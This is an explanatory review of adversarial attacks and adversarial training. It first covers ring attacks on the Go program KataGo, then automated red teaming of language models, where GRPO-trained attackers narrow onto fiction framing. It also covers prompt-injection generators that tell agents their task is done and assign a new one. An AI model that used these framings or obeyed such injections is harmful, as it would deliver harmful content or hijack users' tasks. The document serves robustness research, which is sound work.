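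| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | Ring | 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Ring | 81% (512) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The last column includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The vision transformer's figure is so high because that defender trained for only 563 GPU-days, though it still played at the level of top humans with enough search.

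The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones, as if KataGo could then take one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

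In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer ring attack to KataGo's training. The gift adversary's win rate fell from 91% to zero, and the ring adversary's fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues nevertheless found another ring attack that beat the May 2024 network. KataGo can quickly learn to stop a particular adversary, but that training doesn't protect it well against the next one.

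### Narrow adversaries and poor generalisation

The nine-round defence comes closest to the training described in the claim, because both sides kept learning. Every adversary in the series used a ring attack, though the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it differed. Each adversary began as a copy of the previous one, which may have made it easier to adjust the old attack than to look for another kind.

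KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against. At 256 visits, it won more than 95% of games against the latest one, and it generally kept beating the earlier ones. But a separately trained adversary beat the final version of KataGo in 81% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues started this adversary from an early version that didn't yet use rings, hoping it would find a different attack, but it learned to use rings anyway.

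After training against ring attacks, KataGo lost to another ring attack, whereas the simplest version of the claim predicts that it would lose to a different kind of attack. To a human, the differences between the ring attacks are small, and a beginner can easily learn to defend against all of them. KataGo learned to handle the examples it had seen without learning the general idea. Its adversaries were narrow, but training them to find other kinds of attack wouldn't necessarily have fixed this. A wider range of ring attacks might have helped more.

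Adversarial training can also narrow the adversary's range of strategies. The ring adversary trained against the December 2023 network nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, while the original adversary's shapes had varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had removed many of the weak points, so that only a precise version of the attack still worked. If so, the adversary settled on one pattern because the defender had improved, and such narrowing is not a sign that training had failed.

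### Is the network or the training to blame?

The vision transformer's losses suggest that convolutional networks aren't the only cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since an agent that only plays an opponent with the same strength and approach may have little incentive to explore unusual positions. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or another design, would do better.

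A later experiment complicates both explanations. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers with a purely convolutional network of the same depth. Both learned 19-by-19 Go by imitating a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Each network then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. The adversary succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one.

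The network's design clearly matters. The convolutional network had the weakness without ever playing against itself, so self-play can't be the only cause. Large rings are probably rare in self-play and in games between strong humans, and this shortage of examples could explain both results.

Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network, so their test is weak evidence of how it would cope with one. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but 78% to a retrained one at 65,536 visits. Transformers may soon be more common in Go programs, since KataGo's May 2026 release, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, added experimental support for training them.

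KataGo remains very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but only with a two-stone handicap in his favour. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and avoiding aggressive fighting. IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he said before the match that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible. By contrast, the expert who used the ring attack gave an earlier version of KataGo nine stones and won. Shin played a newer version but didn't use that attack, so the match doesn't show whether the weakness remains. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024.

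### Does it matter if the losing positions are rare?

One reply is that these positions rarely arise in normal games. Wang and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited the weaknesses before, although many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. The ring attack makes little difference to someone who wants a practice partner or help analysing a game.

This rarity also makes the weakness hard to remove by ordinary training. Suppose a program meets a dangerous ring in one game out of 10,000 and always loses that game. Fixing the fault would raise its win rate by 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. But an adversary that can steer nine games out of ten into such a position would win 90% of the time. A position's frequency in ordinary play is therefore a poor measure of the risk from an opponent who is looking for it.

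### Could a proof rule out such attacks?

Guo and colleagues (2023) proposed a provable defence against adversarial policies in two-player games. A Nash equilibrium is the natural basis for such a guarantee in a zero-sum game. A player that follows an equilibrium strategy can't do worse than the value of the game, even against an opponent it has never met. If two Go players take each colour equally often and there are no draws, that value is a 50% win rate. An adversary wins 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so under these assumptions KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 47 percentage points.

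Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, but KataGo evidently hadn't reached one. A proof about a training method applies to the finished player only if the actual training met the proof's conditions. Go also has about 10¹⁷² positions, far too many for anyone to check the finished player exactly.

Methods that aim more directly at equilibrium may work better than KataGo's training. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly adjusts a strategy to reduce regret over past decisions, has produced programs that beat professional poker players, but it is hard to scale to very large games. Another method that approximates equilibria has worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger game tree than Go's. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying such methods in Go, as well as training against populations of opponents like the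 league used for StarCraft or the one Czempin and Gleave studied in 2022.

### Is a more expensive attack a sign of progress?

A defence can be useful without stopping every opponent. If each new attack takes much more computing to find than the last, finding another may eventually become impractical. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by Tseng and colleagues, says that the new attacks took more computing than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

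The nine rounds of adversarial training made KataGo harder to beat when it searched a lot, but a new adversary needed less training to beat it when it searched little. The separately trained adversary that beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits, after about 1,400 GPU-days of training in total. The original ring adversary had needed about 2,200 GPU-days, but it won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 256 visits, the new adversary was winning over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original had managed against the undefended program.

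KataGo's own defence was not clearly harder to attack in the May 2024 network than in the December 2023 network. The ring adversary trained against the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to the project website *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 56% at 65,536 visits. Its last stage of training took 293 GPU-days, compared with about 1,100 for the earlier adversary. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier training run may have happened to settle on a narrow attack that was difficult to improve. The compute used to train one successful attack can therefore be a misleading measure of a defender's robustness.

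The defender also had an advantage in computing, since training the adversaries over the nine rounds took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might make KataGo fully robust, if researchers could find new attacks with less computing. But an attacker doesn't always need to run a new search, since a human expert learned to carry out several of the attacks on the defended programs by hand.

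## Do attackers trained against language models narrow, and where does the narrowing begin?

A Go player chooses from at most a few hundred moves each turn, but an attacker writing to a language model can send any text. It can hide a harmful request inside a story or ask for the answer in an unusual format. If such attackers narrow, a shortage of possible attacks is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

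Developers call the deliberate search for a system's failures red teaming. When a language model does the searching, training usually repeats four steps:

1. The attacker receives a harmful request and writes several messages meant to make the defender comply with it.
2. The defender answers each message.
3. A judge, usually a third model, scores the answers.
4. An update makes the attacker more likely to write the messages that scored well and less likely to write the others.

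### Scoring each attack against its group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular way to do the last step, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for training models on mathematics problems. In red teaming, it compares each attack with the other attacks written for the same request:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the attacker writes 16 messages for a request and earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure.

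| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A positive advantage makes an attack more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all 16 attacks succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group. A lone success gets a very large positive advantage. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups where nearly all the results are the same.

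The advantage calculation uses only the attacks' scores, not their text. If eight attacks succeed, each gets an advantage of +1, whether they use eight different ideas or the same idea eight times. The usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages repetition, but developers often give it little weight.

### An early collapse

Attackers were narrowing before GRPO existed. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot that stayed fixed during training. Both were versions of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. A classifier estimated how likely each reply was to be offensive, and the attacker's reward rose with that estimate.

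They tried three strengths of KL penalty. The table's last column gives the share of unique three-word sequences in the questions, a simple measure of variety.

| Attacker | Offensive replies | Unique three-word sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any training | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned on successful questions | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.40 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
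| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.30 | 42.3% | 23.3% |

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". They typically asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned attacker in the second row, and with the strongest penalty it barely reduced variety any further. The objective gave the penalty a weight of α and the reward a weight of 1 − α, so lowering α from 0.40 to 0.30 weakened the penalty relative to the reward by just over a third. That was enough to turn a varied attacker into one that mostly generated a single question. The exponential formula for the optimal attacker also predicts a sudden change of this kind.

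*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) found that a stronger penalty brings back variety but makes the attacks much less effective. It explains that the penalty holds the attacker close to a starting model that may be bad at red teaming. It also points out that neither the reward nor the penalty encourages the attacker to try anything new. An attacker can therefore keep some randomness in its wording and still repeat a few questions that have already worked.

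### Fiction as the favourite disguise

In June 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues applied GRPO to attackers and defenders in a method they call AdvGRPO. The language model GPT-4.1 served as the judge. It gave each of the defender's answers three scores from 0 to 10, for how well the answer matched the harmful request (a), how harmful it was (c) and how detailed it was (d). The attack reward was

a(c + d)/200,

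so an answer that was off the topic earned nothing, however harmful it was. A second reward, with half the weight, scored the attacker's own message for staying faithful to the request, reading well and following the strategy in its instructions. The method normalises each reward within its group before adding them, which stops either one from dominating.

The attacker first trained alone against a fixed defender, and co-training then alternated between the two models every ten steps. The attacker needed this head start because refusing weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones, so a defender facing an untrained attacker soon dominated.

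Training made the attackers much more successful. An attacker with 14 billion parameters, limited to one message, succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 23.3% of test requests before training and 79.1% afterwards. In conversations of up to five messages, its success rate rose from 59.1% to 90.0%. The conversational attacker also succeeded on 82 to 93% of requests against three models it had never trained against. Models whose safety training had been removed were willing to attack, but they succeeded on at most 22.5% of the same test requests with a single message, so an attacker also has to learn what works.

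Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an attacker trained for 200 steps had learned a narrow set of attacks. When they sampled eight attacks for each test request, the attacker almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel, and only the wording changed. Two fixes aimed at the randomness of individual word choices didn't produce different strategies. The researchers blame the reward, which favours any framing that reliably works and gives the attacker no incentive to try others.

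The researchers' evidence for that explanation is limited. They didn't report the same measures of variety for the untrained attacker, so the size of the decline is unknown. The attacker faced a fixed GPT-4.1, so this comparison can't show what co-training adds. The second reward may also have contributed to the decline, since it favoured messages that followed the strategy in the instructions. The researchers didn't try training with several sets of instructions.

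Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *CoFiBreak* that attackers can collapse onto a narrow set of prompts when they are rewarded only for success. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes prompt-injection attackers that vary their wording but keep to a few strategies.

### A reproduction with a simpler reward

Tava's three runs avoided some of these complications and retained 61 to 63% of their original spread. The only reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the attacker's instructions didn't suggest any strategies. For each update, a 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. The defender, a smaller model called Phi-4-mini, updated once for every two attacker updates. The judge was a classifier from HarmBench, a standard red-teaming benchmark.

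After each attacker update, Tava collected eight attacks on each of 26 other requests. A separate model called an encoder turned every attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings ended up close together. Let d(b, u) be the average distance between pairs of attacks on request b after update u. Attack diversity retention is

Σ d(b, u) / Σ d(b, 0),

where both sums run over the same requests and update 0 is the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means that the original spread remains. In the second run, the average distance had fallen from 0.228 to 0.137 after the last update, a retention of 0.60.

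Retention of variety rose as high as 1.41 in one run and 1.66 in another during the first two updates, and stayed clearly below 0.75 only late in training. By the end, the first attack succeeded on 58 to 85% of requests, up from at most 4% before training.

Tava also sorted successful attacks into seven broad families. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Format transformation, which asks for the harmful content in a form such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% to 16%.

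The runs behind these averages differed widely. In the first run, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes at the last update, so that attacker had nearly settled on one family. In the third, hypothetical framing made up 32%, contextual manipulation (a harmless-looking backstory) made up 30%, and two other families made up 17 to 19% each. Only 13 to 21% of the final attacks counted as near-duplicates.

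Retention can also stay high when an attacker uses few strategies. Song and colleagues compared attacks on the same request, using two encoders and two ways of classifying strategies. The average distance between attacks that shared a strategy was only 19 to 29% smaller than between attacks with different strategies, so an attacker that switched from a different strategy every time to a single strategy could still retain 71 to 81% of its spread. A retention threshold of 0.75 might miss that change. Retention fell further for Tava's attackers, so their attacks had probably also become more alike in other ways, such as the setting of the story. The comparison is rough because Tava used a different encoder and different attacks.

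The statistics may also be slightly optimistic because Tava decided to stop training, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that all three runs had fallen below the threshold. The experiment had no comparison run, so it couldn't show what had caused the narrowing.

### Six possible causes

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava's follow-up, looks for the cause by recording every stage of training. It considers six candidates:

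1. **Defender adaptation:** the defender learns to refuse some attacks, which leaves fewer that work.
2. **Success edge:** some attacks work better than others even when the defender and judge stay fixed.
3. **Reward reinforcement:** training makes successful attacks more common, so the next batch contains more attacks like them.
4. **Row cap:** each update uses at most 512 of the scored attacks, and that sample might overrepresent some kinds.
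5. **Update size:** a few very large updates might push the attacker into a narrow range of attacks.
6. **Measurement:** attacks may seem more alike for some other reason, such as having become longer.

A success edge and reward reinforcement could work together. The edge would determine which attacks gain ground, and reinforcement would enlarge their lead.

Tava ran three arms of the experiment for 24 iterations each, with one attacker update per iteration. The first arm trained the attacker and defender together, the second froze the defender, and the third matched the first but halved the attacker's learning rate. All three started from the same models and random seed. The success rates below count individual attacks against the untrained defender, so the arms are comparable.

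| Measure | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversity retained, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retained, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks, iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Successful attacks, iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |
| Training attacks with the most common opening, iterations 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

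An "opening" is an attack's first four words. By the end, at least 80% of the training attacks in each of the co-trained and frozen-defender arms had the same opening.

The attacker trained at half the learning rate had hardly learned to attack by iteration 12, when it seemed to retain nearly all its variety. When 50 to 60% of its attacks were succeeding, it retained about 0.71 of its spread, less than the co-trained attacker's 0.87 at the same level of success. Each of these averages covers only one to four checkpoints, and they provide no evidence that slower learning protects variety once the attacker becomes effective.

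The attacks also became more alike across different harmful requests. In the co-trained arm, the average distance between attacks on different requests fell from 0.232 to 0.136, and the attacker mostly used the same pattern for every request.

### Why an adapting defender only delayed the narrowing

Retention fell below 0.75 at iteration 10 with the frozen defender and at iteration 16 with co-training, so the attacker can narrow even when the defender doesn't adapt. By iteration 24, retention in the two arms differed by 0.033, about the normal variation between runs at that stage.

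In the two-route game, the attacker has a reason to switch once the defender learns to block its favourite route. Here the favourite attacks kept working. Tava compared new attacks whose closest match in the previous iteration had succeeded with new attacks whose closest match had failed. In the co-trained arm, the first group's success rate was 14.1 percentage points higher just after a defender update, and 12.7 points higher when the defender hadn't changed. If the defender had learned to stop the attacks that had succeeded before, this advantage should have shrunk after an update.

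The defender learned from its training examples. In later rounds, it favored the preferred answer more strongly than the untrained defender did on every training pair that Tava checked. Yet in the last four iterations of co-training, 57 to 65% of new attacks still succeeded against it, even though more than 80% of the new attacks began the same way.

The second part of the claim, that the defender learns to counter the attacker's few strategies, largely failed in this experiment. The attacker had narrowed, but the defender still hadn't learned to stop the attacker's main pattern. One likely reason is that the defender was trained lightly, with each update taking about 12 optimisation steps and using at most 64 successful attacks. A defender that trained harder might force the attacker to switch strategies or might overfit to the attacker's main pattern, but these runs can't show which.

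Even the six-iteration delay is uncertain. The first defender update came after iteration 2, so until then the co-trained and frozen-defender arms had identical settings, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2. The co-trained arm also stayed unusually varied, retaining 0.891 at iteration 12, compared with 0.70 to 0.76 in Tava's three earlier co-training runs. The frozen-defender arm's 0.496 is still well below all four co-trained runs, so the defender's updates probably did slow the narrowing, though by less than the comparison of these two arms suggests.

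### Why the reward is the leading suspect

Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general from the first update onward. Tava found this at all 72 attacker updates in the records of the three earlier runs. The 72 updates aren't independent confirmations, because each attacker developed from its own earlier versions. A random selection of attacks would on average be as spread out as the full set, so the success test was selecting a narrower group. The three new arms had the same pattern, with successful attacks 7 to 30% less spread out than all valid attacks on the same requests.

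Hypothetical framing illustrates how this selection could build up. In the first three updates of the earlier runs, this framing made up 7 to 8% of all attacks but 10 to 18% of the successful ones. In the last three, it made up 41 to 74% of all attacks, depending on the run.

A success-only reward can turn a modest advantage like this into dominance, as figures from the end of the co-trained arm show. Attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the others 52% of the time. Suppose 87% of attacks use that opening. The overall success rate is then

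0.87 × 0.62 + 0.13 × 0.52 ≈ 0.607,

and the standard deviation is √(0.607 × 0.393) ≈ 0.488. The average advantage of the less common attacks is therefore about

(0.52 − 0.607) / 0.488 ≈ −0.18.

Attacks with the common opening have an average advantage of about +0.03. Training would make the alternatives less likely even though they work more than half the time, because attacks with the common opening work slightly more often. Tava recorded average advantages of +0.07 to +0.28 for the common opening from iteration 9 to 14, while it was taking over. From iteration 17 to 21, its average advantage was close to zero, and the alternatives averaged −0.12 to −0.18.

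Nothing in the training strongly counteracted the pressure to narrow. The reward had no term for variety, and the KL penalty had a weight of only 0.005.

Research on reasoning models fits this account. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces their loss of randomness mainly to tokens (words or pieces of words) in outputs with a positive advantage, meaning outputs that scored above a baseline. *DeepSeekMath* found that training made a model's most common answer correct more often, but didn't raise the model's chance of being right at least once in many attempts.

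Red teaming differs from that second result, because Tava's attackers learned to succeed on requests where they had failed before. At least one of eight attacks succeeded on 15 to 23% of test requests before training and on all of them afterward, even though the attacks became less varied.

### The remaining suspects

The row cap had little effect. The 512 attacks chosen for each update were almost exactly as varied as all the attacks on the same requests. Averaged over six iterations, the most common opening was at most 20% more frequent among the chosen attacks than among all the attacks.

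The attacker also narrowed without very large updates. With half the learning rate, every update was small, but the attacker still lost almost 30% of its spread. Large updates may, however, have made the attacker narrow sooner in the frozen-defender arm. Its average KL divergence from the starting model was 192 after its first update, compared with about 2 in the co-trained arm, and 2,562 after its second. No defender had yet been updated in either arm, so freezing the defender did not cause this difference.

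Tava also examined the lone successes that GRPO reinforces so strongly. In the earlier runs, groups with a single success supplied 45 to 66% of all positive advantage during the first three updates, but only 2 to 8% during the last three. The attacks kept narrowing after those groups contributed little, although their early influence could have lasted.

Attack length explains some of the decline. The average attack grew from 221 characters to between 311 and 418, and longer attacks tend to be closer together by this measure even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention at iteration 24 was 0.68 with co-training, 0.57 with the frozen defender and 0.84 with half the learning rate. Length could account for about half the apparent narrowing in the half-learning-rate arm, but much less in the other two. The adjustment is rough because most attacks were long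 by iteration 24.

A measure based on wording showed no narrowing. It counts the three-word sequences that two attacks have in common, and there were very few at any stage. But two attacks with the same four-word opening share only two such sequences from that opening, so the measure would barely rise even if the opening were very common. The low counts do show that the attacker wasn't copying whole messages.

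In one of the earlier runs, successful attacks became more evenly spread across the broad attack families, while attacks within each family became more similar. An attacker can therefore narrow while still using several families, so counting families is not enough to detect narrowing.

### How strong is the case against the reward?

The same classifier decided which attacks succeeded in both of Tava's studies, and no person or second judge checked its decisions. If it labels fictional answers harmful too often, the attacker may have learned to exploit that bias instead of a weakness in the defender. Tava does not resolve which of these happened.

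The AdvGRPO results make it less likely that a quirk of one judge explains the attacker's move to fiction. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different judge and a different defender, and their attacker also settled on fiction. But the attackers in both experiments started from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, so a tendency in that model might explain why both settled on fiction. Training would have to bring that tendency out, since only about 5% of the untrained attacker's messages in Tava's follow-up used hypothetical framing.

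If reward reinforcement explains the narrowing, the attack families that are overrepresented among successes should grow most in the next iteration. The correlation between overrepresentation and growth was close to zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01), which fits that explanation poorly. It was stronger in the three new arms (0.65, 0.49 and 0.30). The family labels may be too broad to capture what training was reinforcing, but that would also make them weak evidence for reward reinforcement.

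Tava didn't check whether each update made a fixed set of successful attacks more likely, which would have measured the link more directly. Each arm had only one seed, and most of the analyses, including everything after iteration 12, were exploratory.

Most importantly, no arm of the experiment changed the reward. The attacker still narrowed when the experiment removed defender adaptation and when it reduced the size of the updates, so the reward is the leading explanation, largely by elimination. A more direct test would add a reward for attacks that differ from one another and keep the rest of the training the same.

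## Does a more successful attacker produce a more robust defender?

An attacker that uses a single trick on every task can have the same success rate as one that uses several. A defender trained against the single-trick attacker would learn less, so a developer who picks the attacker with the highest success rate may be choosing poor training data. *PIPETTE* tests this by comparing two attackers and the defenders trained on their attacks.

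The experiment uses indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. The researchers ran two attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 task pairs. Each pair combines a user's task with something the attacker wants the agent to do. Both generators use GRPO to train a language model to write injections, in this case against a small, frozen agent. The researchers kept every injection that worked during 250 training steps.

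| Agent under attack | Generator | Task pairs broken at least once | Successful attacks collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 |
| Llama-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 |

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) designed the generator in *PISmith* for targets that block almost every attack. When successes are rare, training multiplies their advantage by up to 5, so that the attacker learns more from them. It also adds a bonus for randomness when the attacker's wording becomes too predictable. Both effects weaken as the success rate rises, so an attacker that has found one working strategy can exploit it but has less pressure to explore others.

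### Training on each collection

The researchers trained new defenders on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the defender learned to copy what the undefended agent had done on the same task without an injection. In reinforcement learning, the defender received a reward of 1 for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise.

They then tested each defender on 40 task pairs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, using three held-out attacks. ChatInject is a fixed set of injections that imitate chat formatting. The other two, TAP and Genetic, rewrite an injection up to about 250 times in response to what the agent does. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack on each defender, with the number of broken pairs in brackets.

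| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

Zorz (2026) stresses in the news report *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on the bigger collection were easier to hijack in three of the four tests. That is true, but two of those three differences amount to one or two task pairs. The Llama-8B results are also weak evidence about the effect of attacker strength, because the two generators were almost equally successful against that model.

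The evidence therefore comes mainly from Qwen3-4B, where PISmith broke twice as many training tasks. After reinforcement learning, the defender trained on PISmith's attacks lost on eight more pairs than the other defender. If the two defenders were equally robust and the 40 results for each were independent, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten. After supervised training on the same two collections, the defender trained on PISmith's attacks lost on one fewer pair.

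The training method mattered at least as much as the choice of attacker, and a collection of attacks that looks like poor training data under one method can work well under another. With PISmith's attacks, switching from reinforcement learning to supervised training reduced the number of broken pairs from 19 to 5, although the supervised agent also became worse at ordinary tasks.

Reporting only the most successful attack also hides which attacks each defender was weak against. Against the undefended Llama-8B, TAP succeeded on 7.5% of the same 40 pairs and Genetic on 17.5%. After reinforcement learning, the highest rate for any attack was at least 25%. Either training made the agent more vulnerable to TAP or Genetic, or ChatInject was the most successful attack, but we can't tell which from the maximum alone.

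Because each search could need about 250 attempts per pair, the researchers chose 40 pairs on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B, ten from each of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. They gave priority to pairs on which the agent had also finished the user's task. The evaluation is therefore a stress test of known weak points, not an estimate of how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

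Besides their success rates, the attackers differed in how many injections they tried. At each step, both generators worked on four task pairs, but RL-Hammer wrote 32 candidates for each pair and PISmith wrote 16, so RL-Hammer tried about 32,000 injections and PISmith about 16,000. Against Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer collected an average of 23 successful attacks for each pair it broke, compared with 19 for PISmith. The comparison can't separate the effect of a higher success rate from the effects of these and other differences between the two algorithms.

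### Do the collected strategies explain unseen attacks?

The researchers suspect that PISmith broke more tasks by using the same few strategies more widely. One such strategy tells the agent that the user's task is already finished and gives it a new one. Thousands of injections could share that idea while differing in their wording and in the task they attack. To test this explanation, the researchers measured how well the strategies in each collection account for ChatInject's attacks:

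1. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how it redirects the agent, leaving out details of the particular task.
2. An encoder turns each explanation into a list of numbers.
3. An algorithm finds 32 basic components that can be combined, a few at a time, to approximate all the explanations.
4. For each ChatInject attack, the same kind of calculation picks out the components that best match its explanation. Another language model reads descriptions of the top five and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack. The researchers rescale this rating to run from 0 to 1.

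The third step is called sparse dictionary learning. If the columns of X are the explanations, the columns of D are the components and Γ holds the weights used to combine them, the algorithm minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α Σ|Γᵢⱼ|,

while limiting the length of each component. The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises large weights and drives many of them to zero, so each explanation uses only a few components.

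The researchers repeated the measurement nine times, each time adding the attacks from another 25 training steps. If a generator kept finding strategies relevant to ChatInject, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the first two measurements.

This fits the suspicion that new successes mostly repeated old strategies. Although PISmith's score drifts downward, the defender still has as many strategies to learn from as before, because each collection only grows. The researchers suggest that the score may fall because repeated strategies dominate the calculation. With only 32 components available, the algorithm might then represent rarer strategies less well.

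The rating is also strict. Suppose an attack has two critical parts, which count 2 points each, and a minor part, which counts 1. If the components explain one critical part and the minor one, they cover 3 of 5 points, or 60%. The grader's instructions give a rating of 2 for anything from 30% up to 75%, then subtract 1 for the missing critical part. The attack's rescaled score is then 0, the same as if the components had explained nothing, so a low average could hide a good deal of partial overlap.

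Nobody has checked the grader's ratings against human judgments. The measure also covers only ChatInject, so it can't show whether the collections lacked the strategies that TAP and Genetic used. The researchers don't claim that low coverage is the only cause of the weaker defenders.

An attacker's high success rate doesn't in itself make the defender less robust. When the researchers rewarded their own attacker for finding new strategies, it succeeded on more training tasks than PISmith on both models, and training against its attacks produced the most robust defender in all four settings.

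### A larger attacker in co-training

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a stronger attacker produced a better defender. They co-trained the same 7-billion-parameter defender with either a 7-billion-parameter or a 14-billion-parameter attacker, using the same method and rewards. In separate tests of attackers trained alone, the larger one succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 79.5% of HarmBench requests with a single message, compared with 69.5% for the smaller one.

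The table gives the share of prompts in four collections that drew a harmful answer from each defender. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", contains jailbreaks that people shared online.

| Attacker used in co-training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
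| 14 billion parameters | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

Moving to the larger attacker cut the success rate by 42% on HarmBench and by a third on WildJailbreak, but by only 7% on DAN. These figures come from one training run per attacker. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their full method with three random seeds, the DAN rate had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so the 1.7-point drop there could easily be noise. The standard deviation on HarmBench was 1.2 points, which makes the 3.4-point drop there more convincing.

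Some of that improvement may come from refusing more often. The defender trained with the larger attacker answered 88.8% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 95.6% for the other defender.

A second experiment helps explain why the attacker's strength matters. When Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped the attacker's head start, the average attack success rate rose from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench and from 22.9% to 29.4% on DAN. If the attacker nearly always fails, the defender's answers all get similar scores, so GRPO has few differences in score to learn from.

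Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker's narrow range may explain the remaining weakness on DAN, but they didn't train a defender against more varied attacks to test this. They also didn't report whether the larger attacker used more varied attacks than the smaller one, so the larger attacker's advantage may not come from strength alone.

A large attacker isn't essential either. The researchers compare their results with AdvGame, an earlier co-training method that used a 7-billion-parameter attacker with the same defender model. AdvGame's defender matched their best HarmBench result of 4.7%, and its DAN rate was only 10.3%. AdvGame updates its models by comparing preferred and rejected outputs instead of using GRPO, so the training method may account for the difference.

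### When a less successful attacker teaches more

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, varied the attacks while keeping the rest of the defender's training the same. They trained their attacker by reinforcement learning, without showing it any examples of jailbreaks. For comparison, they trained another defender on attacks from PAIR, a method in which a language model revises its prompt after each refusal.

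PAIR gets past refusals more often than CHASE, but training on PAIR's attacks produced a weaker defender. Averaged over five attack methods, training on the CHASE attacks reduced a score for harmful answers by 43.2%, compared with 28.6% for training on PAIR's. The five methods included PAIR, so the defender trained on PAIR was tested partly on a method it had already seen in training.

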